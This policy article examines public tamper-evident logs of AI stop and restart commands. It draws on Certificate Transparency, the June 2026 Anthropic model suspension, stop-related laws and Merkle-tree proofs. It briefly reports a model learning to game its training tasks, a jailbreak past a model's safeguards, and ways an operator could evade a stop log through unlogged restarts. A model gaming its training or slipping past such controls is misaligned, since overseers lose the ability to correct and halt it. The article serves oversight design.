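# Public tamper-evident logs of AI stop and restart commands

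## What a public log of stop and restart commands is

A public tamper-evident log of AI stop and restart commands is a record, open to anyone, of every order to halt an AI system or let it run again, and of every change to the cryptographic keys that can sign such orders. "Tamper-evident" means that outsiders can detect tampering by the log's keeper, although the log cannot prevent it. The model is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that began in 2013 and now covers the security certificates of nearly all public websites. As of December 2026, no public log of AI stop commands appears to be in operation, so the evidence about how one would perform comes mostly from related fields.

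Suppose a company runs three hundred AI agents that order stock from its suppliers, and on a Monday night somebody stops them all. A week later, the suppliers and a regulator want to know who stopped the agents and who, if anyone, restarted them. According to the company's log file, the head of security stopped them at 21:14 on Monday and the head of operations restarted them at 08:00 on Thursday. But one supplier has an order from the agents dated Wednesday. Either the supplier is mistaken, or the agents were running for a day while everyone outside the company believed they were stopped. The suppliers and the regulator can't use the file to decide which, because the company can edit it.

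### The parties and the entries

The stop authority is the person or body that can order a halt. It may be inside the company, as in this example, or outside it. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The enforcement point is the machine or software that carries out the order, such as the program that starts and ends the agents' processes.

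Because the operator of a log can cheat, independent witnesses check that each new version of the log only adds to the previous one, and countersign it. They can do this without understanding the entries. Monitors read the entries and look for ones that should not be there, so they have to know enough about the AI system to recognise a suspicious entry.

The log holds stop commands (signed orders to halt), resume commands (signed orders to run again), and key changes, which add, replace or revoke a key that can sign either command. Key changes need to be logged because anyone who can slip a new key onto the list of valid ones can then sign a resume command that passes every check. Without a record of the change, readers would see a properly signed order and not learn that the signer had acquired the key an hour earlier.

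The supplier's Wednesday order points to a quiet restart: a stopped system running again without a resume command that outsiders can see.

### Hashes, signatures and why an ordinary log file is not enough

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash (32 bytes for SHA-256, which Certificate Transparency uses). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma changes it. Because nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, the hash works as a fingerprint of the file.

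A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly that message.

An append-only log combines hashes and signatures. At regular intervals, the log operator computes a single hash over all the entries and signs it, together with the number of entries and the time. This signed record is called a signed tree head because the operator arranges the hashes in a tree. Suppose the log had 41 entries on Tuesday morning and an insurer saved the signed tree head. If the operator later deletes Monday's stop command or inserts a resume command among the old entries, the first 41 entries will no longer produce the hash the insurer saved. The operator also can't disown that hash, because it signed it.

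Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, an explanation for programmers by one of the system's designers, begins with the simplest way to check such a log, in which every reader downloads all of it from time to time and compares copies with other readers. That works but wastes bandwidth. With the tree, readers can instead check a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log (an inclusion proof) and another showing that today's log contains the whole of yesterday's (a consistency proof). A dishonest operator can still show different versions to different readers, which is called a split view. Readers catch this by comparing signed tree heads. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the standard that first defined the system, treat two conflicting heads from the same log as cryptographic proof that the log has misbehaved.

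An ordinary log file has none of this. Its owner can add, delete or redate a line, and someone who reads the file a week later has nothing to compare it with. This also hurts honest owners, because if the company in the example really did keep its agents off until Thursday, it can't use the file to prove that.

### DigiNotar

The real case involved DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities issue certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular web domain. A browser relies on a certificate when it opens a secure connection. Browsers trusted several hundred certificate authorities, as Laurie points out, and any of them could vouch for any domain.

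*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the DigiNotar breach, describes how an intruder entered the outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that managed certificates on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff noticed on 19 July, when they repaired a broken routine test and it found certificates with no matching administrative record. They revoked the ones they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the incident, but they had missed a certificate for google.com. Someone used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

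The interception became known on 28 August because one Gmail user posted a browser warning on a Google support forum. Google had built an extra check for its own sites into Chrome that other browsers lacked. Tori Egherman of the human rights group Arseh Sevom said in Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011), "If this had been Yahoo, we wouldn't know it."

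DigiNotar kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could therefore treat suspicious entries only as weak clues and could conclude nothing from their absence. They identified 531 rogue certificates but could not call the list complete. DigiNotar also had no records of whether and when its staff had used the smartcards that activated its signing keys, apart from one card that had reportedly stayed in a vault. After a similar breach at a stop authority, an outsider would first ask for records of which orders went out and who had active keys at the time. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

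### How Certificate Transparency works

Adam Langley, another of the designers, explains in ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2012), his notes for a talk to internet engineers, that making every authority publish the certificates it issues helps only when the authority has made a mistake. A dishonest authority, or an intruder in an honest one, would leave the bad certificate off the list. Someone else therefore has to keep the log, and browsers need a way to tell whether a certificate is in it. The resulting procedure works as follows.

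1. The certificate authority prepares a precertificate, a draft that browsers will not accept, and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log operator returns a signed receipt. The receipt is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority embeds the receipts in the final certificate, and the website presents that certificate to every visiting browser.
4. The browser checks the receipts. If there are too few, it displays an error page and does not load the site.
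5. Domain owners, or monitoring services that they sign up to, read the logs and look for certificates that nobody ordered.

The designers first wanted each certificate to carry proof that it was already in the log. But a reliable log runs on machines in several places, and getting them to agree on a new version could take hours or even days during an outage. The authorities would not wait that long, Laurie reports, so the receipt is only a promise to log the certificate. This means a bad certificate can work for a while before anyone can see it. The Certificate Transparency project puts the usual limit on this delay at 24 hours. For a newer type of log, Google requires one minute or less, according to Google Chrome's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*.

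Log operators do not judge whether a certificate is proper. Laurie and colleagues say that the logs neither prevent nor detect wrongly issued certificates, and depend on interested parties to look for them. Browsers reject certificates that have not been logged, so an attacker who wants a bad certificate accepted has to publish it where those parties can see it. To get around this, according to ImperialViolet, an attacker has to compromise a certificate authority and a quorum of logs, and then either cut the victim off from the rest of the network forever or also compromise the victim's auditor. The auditor in that design is a service that signs a statement that it has seen the same state of the log, which makes it similar to the witness.

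Google opened the first Certificate Transparency log in March 2013, but Chrome didn't start refusing all new unlogged certificates until 2018, and Apple followed that October, according to the project's own timeline, *Our Story*. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now typically requires a certificate to have receipts from two logs, or from three if it lasts more than 180 days, signed by at least two different log operators.

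The rule applies even when a violation is accidental. The engineer Andrew Ayer's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, December 2025) lists 16 authorities that mishandled a routine change of logs and so issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected. Nobody had to investigate or persuade those authorities first. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to log the precertificate before they issue the certificate. Google is also testing Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format in which an authority cannot issue a certificate without placing it in a public tree.

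### From certificates to stop commands

Most of the roles carry over.

| Website certificates | AI stops | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority signs certificates | Stop authority signs stop and resume commands | Good |
| Log operator returns a receipt | Log operator returns a receipt | Good |
| Auditor compares signed tree heads | Witness countersigns them | Good |
| Domain owner looks for certificates it never ordered | Monitor looks for commands that nobody should have given | Partial |
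| Browser refuses a certificate without receipts | Enforcement point refuses a resume command without receipts | Poor, unless an outsider controls the enforcement point |

The enforcement point is the counterpart of the browser, but the company running the agents usually owns it, along with the servers. A forged certificate is useless until a browser outside the forger's control accepts it, whereas the company can restart its agents without anyone else's acceptance. It can start the processes by hand, without signing a resume command or submitting anything to the log. The log will still pass every consistency check, even though it has no record of the restart.

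A cloud provider could act as the missing gatekeeper by refusing to start a halted customer's workload until it sees a logged resume command, or a chip maker could build the same check into hardware. Either check would have to be one that the halted company can't control, or exploit when it fails. Chrome stops enforcing its certificate-logging rule if a copy of the browser has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of approved logs. This lets logs be added or retired without neglected browsers blocking many working websites. That is sensible for browsers, but an AI enforcement point with the same timeout would let its owner bypass the check by disconnecting it and waiting.

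Refusing an unlogged stop command can also do more harm than refusing an unlogged resume command. When a browser rejects an unlogged certificate, the user sees an error page. If an enforcement point rejected an unlogged stop command, a system that someone had good reason to halt would keep running. The rule "no receipt, no effect" therefore suits resume commands and key changes, but a stop command has to take effect at once and be logged afterwards.

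A domain owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can easily spot one it didn't. For AI stop and restart commands, the knowledge needed to spot an improper one is scattered among different parties. A company whose agents are stopped without cause will notice without a log, though it may need one to prove who gave the order. Whoever ordered a stop is best placed to recognize an improper restart command, provided that person is still watching. Volume should be less of a problem than it is with certificates, because certificate authorities log billions of them a year, while stop commands might be few enough for one person to read them all.

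Certificate Transparency also leaves out private certificates, and a log with a similar limit would miss many AI systems. DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, told customers that from June it would log every public certificate, and that those who wanted to keep domain names out of the logs should move to private ones. Chrome's logging rule does not apply to private certificates because they do not need the trust of public browsers. An AI model that a company runs only for its own staff is in much the same position, and it may well be one that outsiders would most like the log to cover.

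### Four questions

A log might deter people from abusing the power to stop AI systems, for example by ordering a halt to hurt a competitor or pressuring a safety officer to lift one too early. Studies of how people behave when they know they are being recorded offer some evidence on this, though the people studied were not running AI systems.

Exposing a secret restart is harder because the offender submits nothing to the log, and cryptography can't reveal an entry that was never made. Detection depends on whether outsiders can tell from a data centre's power draw or similar physical signals that machines are working when they should be idle. Draft standards are also relevant because they show what engineers are prepared to specify, though they can't establish that anyone will run the logs they describe or follow their rules. For example, *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes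 an append-only log for the operations of AI agents, modelled on the second version of Certificate Transparency.

Detection delay is the time between an improper act and when someone able to respond notices it. It includes the merge delay, and the rest depends on whether anyone is reading the log. In the DigiNotar case, 49 days passed between the first rogue certificate and the forum post. Certificate logs have run for more than a decade, so this question has the best field data of the four.

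Finally, publishing stop commands reduces privacy and security, because it reveals to competitors and attackers that a particular system was in trouble at a particular hour. The designers of Certificate Transparency faced a similar problem from the start. ImperialViolet's notes from 2012 raise the concern that some companies' certificates contain the names of internal machines. What happened to those names is evidence of what stop logs would leak. Legal texts on incident reporting show how much of the same information companies must already hand over, and to whom.

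## What is recorded today when an AI system is stopped and restarted

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and by that night nobody could use either. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July. The episode is a good test of what outsiders can learn today about a stop and a restart, because journalists, customers and members of Congress were all trying to find out. They had no register to consult. The record consists of Anthropic's own posts, three government letters obtained by reporters, the recollections of unnamed sources, and a post on X by the Secretary of Commerce.

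### The June 2026 episode

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called the government.

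Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from the accounts of people involved. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that the caller did not describe. The deadline passed with the models still running. The demand was made only by phone, so a log of signed commands would not have recorded it. The public knows of it because anonymous sources told a reporter.

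The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The public learned of the order the same day from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company did not name the department that sent the order, and said it gave no specific details of the security concern. A day later, an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

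The stop was broader than the order. The government had barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. An accurate log would have needed one entry for the government's order and another for what the company did. Someone who read only the entry for the order would have concluded that Americans could still use the models.

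The government never published the order. It was an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's demand for a licence "until further notice" and reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Commerce Department declined to comment. In the four days before Bloomberg published the letter, nearly everything the public knew about the order came from the company it had stopped, and a company that preferred to keep quiet could have described the outage as maintenance.

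Even the text of the order left the reason unclear. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic believed that the jailbreak had prompted the order. A log entry with a field for the reason would presumably have listed the foreign intelligence risk, and readers would have had to learn about the jailbreak elsewhere.

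Outsiders had little information during the suspension. On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), that relied on "publicly available accounts" for their understanding of what the department had done. They asked who in the administration could restore access, by what criteria, and whether any other developer had received such a letter. At about the same time, a small technology site wrongly reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 on 19 June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026) retracts the story because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. That page, which the stopped company controls, was the only source the site could check.

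The restart began on 26 June with a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) broke the news within hours that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed off. The letter listed the permitted institutions in an annex, but Semafor did not publish the list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter was therefore a partial resume command whose recipients could change, and a log would have had to record each change to the annex as well as the letter.

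Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June and announced it himself on X. He had made no such announcement of the stop. Frenkel and Swanson, reporting for the New York Times, saw the letter behind the post, in which Lutnick credited Anthropic with steps to address the risks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of those steps, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fox Business noted that it was still unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied the officials.

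Anthropic restored access on 1 July, a day after it received permission. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had only a promise that it would return "as quickly as possible". A log entry for the resume command would have shown them that the model could run, but not that it was running.

Two later events could have added to the public record but added little. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts that a customer sued to overturn the directive, which might have brought the evidence behind it into court, but dropped the suit once access returned. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to. At the same hearing, reported by S&P Global (2026), the committee's senior Democrat,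 Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

Anthropic announced the stop within hours, and the press reported each stage of the restart on the day it happened, so a log would have informed the public only slightly sooner. Its main contribution would have been an authentic text from the start and a way to find out whether other developers had received letters too. Members of Congress could not tell whether Anthropic's letter was the only one or just the only one anyone had talked about. A log would have let them check, provided that the law gave unlogged orders no effect.

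### Requests and private pauses

While Anthropic was negotiating, the government held back another company's model through a request rather than an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

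OpenAI complied the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced a limited preview "at their request" and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 partner companies.

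The end of the delay was just as unclear. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI announced a public launch for two days later. A White House official denied any green light, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

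A command log would have no entry for any of this. The government had only asked for the delay, so nobody signed a stop command, and officially there was no order to lift with a resume command. The public was not yet using the model, so there was also no running service to halt. But the delay affected would-be customers much as an order would have, and there was some pressure to comply with the request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they departed from the voluntary approach.

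This seriously limits any log of commands, because officials who must publish their orders but not their requests have a reason to make requests instead. A rule could require them to log requests too, but somebody would have to decide which conversations count, and in this case the two sides could not agree on whether permission had been given.

Companies also pause their own systems, and they choose whether to tell anyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, gives two examples from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview after finding that the model had learned to game its training tasks. In April the company froze some of its training environments. It disclosed both actions in August. OpenAI, by contrast, announced in the same month that it had paused some internal work on a model, Astra,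 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk. No law that Perez discusses required either company to record these pauses publicly.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The June episode is a single, unusually visible case. Perez tried to find out what normally happens by studying the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version to develop a coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately labelled the other 1,400 by whether the AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a fixed procedure.

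The first of those judgments removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table below breaks down the other 241. Its right-hand column, which is not part of Perez's study, shows who could have made a log entry.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Who could have logged it |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | The company |
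| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | The agency |
| A court order | 41 | The court |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | The provider |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | The system's own software |

Public authorities account for 99 of the 241 stops. A log of government orders alone would have missed the other 142, including every case in which a company withdrew its own product. Nobody gave an order in the 32 automatic cut-offs.

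Perez also examined what was missing in the 972 incidents where nothing stopped the system. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but not available, usually (506 incidents) because nobody had the legal authority to require it. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, the missing element was usually technical rather than legal (30 of 35 such incidents). A log can only record orders that somebody is able to give, so it would have been blank in most of the 972 incidents.

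The database contains only incidents that somebody reported, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to be among them, so 80% is not an estimate of how often AI systems in general go unstopped. Perez also defines a stop narrowly. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over, but a real log would contain many such withdrawals.

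Using language models as coders is a further weakness, which Perez acknowledges. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, and on feasibility in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez notes that kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. More worryingly, the two models can evidently make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing hard cases, and changed the coding in five. The split between legal and technical gaps is weaker still, because Perez has no agreement figure for it and it depends heavily on a decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

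The count of 241 stops is probably reliable enough to show that institutions do most of the stopping. It provides very little information about restarts, because none of the three judgments concerned whether the system ran again, or on whose authority, and news reports about an incident often end with the withdrawal. Someone could exploit this gap to restart a system unnoticed.

### Forty rulebooks, seven binding stop requirements

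The law has the same gap. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. In California, for example, a provider must revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

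Some of these laws create partial records. Vietnam requires developers and providers to notify the authority when they respond to a serious incident, and lets the authority demand a suspension. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require providers to store the relevant records when they limit or stop a service over a major security threat. Laws in California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents but give nobody the power to interrupt a model. Perez finds that none of the forty instruments fully sets out when operation may resume. Perez also notes that existing provisions almost entirely neglect staged, conditional returns like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

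Stopping an agentic system is even harder to record, because it has no single off switch. Perez lists six places where someone can halt one: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If a model provider stops answering requests, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would show what happened. An entry reading "stopped" would be close to useless if it didn't specify what was stopped and where.

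### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. The "covered incidents" that would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown include unintended conduct by the system that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a loss of control over it. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their operators offer them to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The draft of 13 July, ten days before the bill's introduction, deals with records in these clauses:

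| Clause | What it provides | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1)(B) | The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it | The Secretary |
| (c)(2)(A) | The company preserves the model's weights and telemetry after an order | The company keeps it |
| (c)(2)(B) | The company tells operators and users about the order and how it may affect them, as far as practicable | Operators and users |
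| (c)(2)(C) | The company confirms that it has carried out the order | The Secretary |
| (c)(3) | The Secretary verifies this by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review | The Secretary |
| (c)(4) | The Secretary reports the reason for the order, each action ordered and the company's name | Congress |
| (f) | Freedom of information laws do not reach nonpublic information that companies submit | Nobody outside government |

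This record is much better than the one from June. The notice to users would probably make any large shutdown public in practice, since a widely used model has millions of users. The audit would also provide more evidence than a log could, because inspectors would look at the machines and not just at a signed statement that the machines are off.

The bill does not require the Secretary to put the order in writing, sign it or publish it. The report to Congress has no deadline, and Congress has no duty to release it. The disclosure exemption applies to what companies submit, which would include a nonpublic confirmation that the system is off. It does not apply to the Secretary's order, so a reporter could request the order under the ordinary rules, subject to their delays and exemptions.

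The larger omission is that the bill does not specify how the Secretary lifts an order, what evidence would justify lifting it, or whether anyone must tell the users and Congress who heard about the stop that it has ended. The only way it provides to end an order is an appeal. A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who has five days to decide, and the petition counts as refused if the Secretary does not respond. The order stays in force while the Secretary considers the petition. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. If the Secretary simply changed course, as Lutnick did on 26 and 30 June, the bill would not require a record of it.

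The audit could also miss a restart, because it follows the company's confirmation that it has stopped the model, and the bill does not provide for a second audit. A company that stopped its model, passed the inspection and started it again a month later would be breaking the order and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, but nobody would have a specific duty to check. If a public log required a resume command for every restart, the absence of one would at least be some evidence that the model was still stopped.

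The bill might not have applied in June, because researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards but nobody had shown that it had caused deaths, damage on that scale or a loss of control. The government would probably still have used export controls, which would have left the same incomplete record. According to Perez's account in October, the bill was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had one cosponsor. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

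### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mentions both logs and stop buttons but does not connect them. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. High-risk systems are those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

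Article 12 does not require cryptographic or tamper-evident records, although people sometimes describe it that way. The text does not mention hashes, signatures or append-only storage, and it does not make the logs public. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them. An ordinary log file that its owner can edit may well satisfy the article.

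Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list stops and restarts as events to record. A halt after a malfunction would normally be relevant to identifying a risk, so a sensible provider would log it, but the article leaves that to interpretation. It is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd from a distance, whose logs must include the date and time each use began and ended. This is the closest the article comes to requiring a record of stops and restarts, although it would not show who gave the order.

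Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not specify who must be told when someone presses the button, or who may switch the system on again. Perez points out that it also gives no public authority the right to press the button. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if they have reason to think that the system presents a risk. That notice creates an official but non-public record of some stops.

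Authorities have other powers over systems on the market, and the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model such as Fable 5. Articles 12 and 14 do not apply to such a model unless someone builds it into a high-risk system.

As adopted in 2024, the act applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. On that schedule, neither article applies to any high-risk system yet.

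### The Pentagon and the vendor's power to interfere

Under all of these laws, the company that supplies or runs the system is expected to control the switch that stops it. The Pentagon regards that as a danger. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government argues in part that a vendor able to influence its models could interfere with them when the military depends on them. Anthropic has responded in court that it has no back door into the copies of Claude on the military's classified systems and no remote switch to turn them off.

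A federal appeals court accepted the government's argument in September, by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A log of key changes would help with part of this dispute. The military could see whether any Anthropic key could sign a stop command for military systems, and would learn if someone added one. But the log would list only the keys that the enforcement point is supposed to accept. It could not show that the software has no other means of access, and it would not address the subtler worry that a vendor might change a model's behavior through an update, without a stop command.

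## What the cryptography proves and what it cannot

If a public log had held the government's letters to Anthropic in June 2026, anyone could have verified their text and order. But the cryptography could not have shown that the letters gave the real reason for the stop, or that no other developer had received such a letter. A log has integrity if nobody has altered, removed or reordered its entries since the operator added them, and cryptography can prove this to anyone, on assumptions that most cryptographers accept. A log is complete if it contains every event that it should. Cryptography cannot prove completeness, which depends mainly on rules that give unlogged commands no effect.

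### A tree over eight entries

Suppose the log of the company with three hundred agents has eight entries, numbered from 0.

| Number | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0 | Key change: add the head of security's key |
| 1 | Key change: add the head of operations' key |
| 2 | Stop command: monthly test |
| 3 | Resume command: end of test |
| 4 | Stop command: Monday 21:14, signed by the head of security |
| 5 | Key change: Tuesday, replace the head of operations' key |
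| 6 | Resume command: Thursday 08:00, signed by the head of operations |
| 7 | Key change: Friday, add a deputy's key |

The operator arranges them in a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979:

```
                  root
            /              \
       h0123                h4567
       /    \               /    \
    h01      h23         h45      h67
    / \      / \         / \      / \
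  h0   h1  h2   h3     h4   h5  h6   h7
```

The bottom row holds a hash of each entry, and every hash above it covers the two below. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end, the path from entry 4 to the root is:

- h4 = H(0 ‖ entry 4)
- h45 = H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
- h4567 = H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
- root = H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

The leading 0 marks the hash of an entry and the leading 1 marks the hash of a pair. Without these marks, someone could pass off the joined pair h4 ‖ h5 as a single entry.

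A supplier who wants to check that Monday's stop command is in the log needs the command, its position and the signed tree head. The operator then sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: h5, h67 and h0123. The supplier hashes the command to get h4, combines that with h5 to get h45, combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, and combines h4567 with h0123 to get a root. If this matches the root that the operator signed, the command is in the log. The supplier does not need to see the other seven entries.

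The consistency proof works in a similar way. Suppose an insurer saved the signed tree head on Wednesday, when the log had six entries. A tree over six entries splits after the fourth, because four is the largest power of two below six, so the old root was H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45). To show that the log of eight entries only adds to the log of six, the operator sends h45, h67 and h0123. The insurer uses them to compute two roots:

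- Size 6: H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45)
- Size 8: H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67))

If both roots match the signed heads, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had moved Monday's stop command to Tuesday, h45 would have changed, and no one knows how to find a set of hashes that would produce both roots.

Each level of the tree adds one 32-byte hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log2(n) hashes. That is 10 hashes (320 bytes) for a thousand entries and 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a prototype log of AI agents' actions whose inclusion proofs took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

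### Chains, trees and secret keys

A hash chain is a simpler design in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. It detects tampering just as well, but a reader who wants to connect an old entry to the latest hash has to process every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared the two designs on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 800 MB with a hash chain and about 3 KB with their tree.

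A stop log would gain much less from a Merkle tree. For a thousand entries, the hashes in a chain total 32 KB, and Crosby and Wallach accept that chains are workable when there are few events or when every auditor reads them all anyway. The tree is still the better choice, partly because a small device at the enforcement point could check a short proof without storing the log, and partly because existing witness software is designed for Merkle trees.

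Other logs chain their entries with a secret key to provide what cryptographers call forward integrity. The machine uses the key to compute a code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and deletes the original. An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday finds only Wednesday's key and can't work backwards from it to forge Monday's codes.

| Design | Who can check it | What they need | What a dishonest owner can do |
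|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Anyone | A saved hash and every later entry | Show different chains to different readers |
| Merkle log | Anyone | A signed tree head and a short proof | Show different trees to different readers |
| Chain with a secret key | Whoever holds the starting key | The starting key and the entries | Recompute the whole log |

Some versions of the keyed design use public-key signatures so that anyone can check the entries, but they still depend on the owner being honest until the break-in. Forward integrity protects only the entries written before an intruder arrives. It would probably not have helped much at DigiNotar, where the intruder reached the certificate servers nine days before issuing the first rogue certificate, because investigators needed the later entries. A stop log also has the problem that the company that owns the machine may be the suspect.

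### What cryptographers have proved

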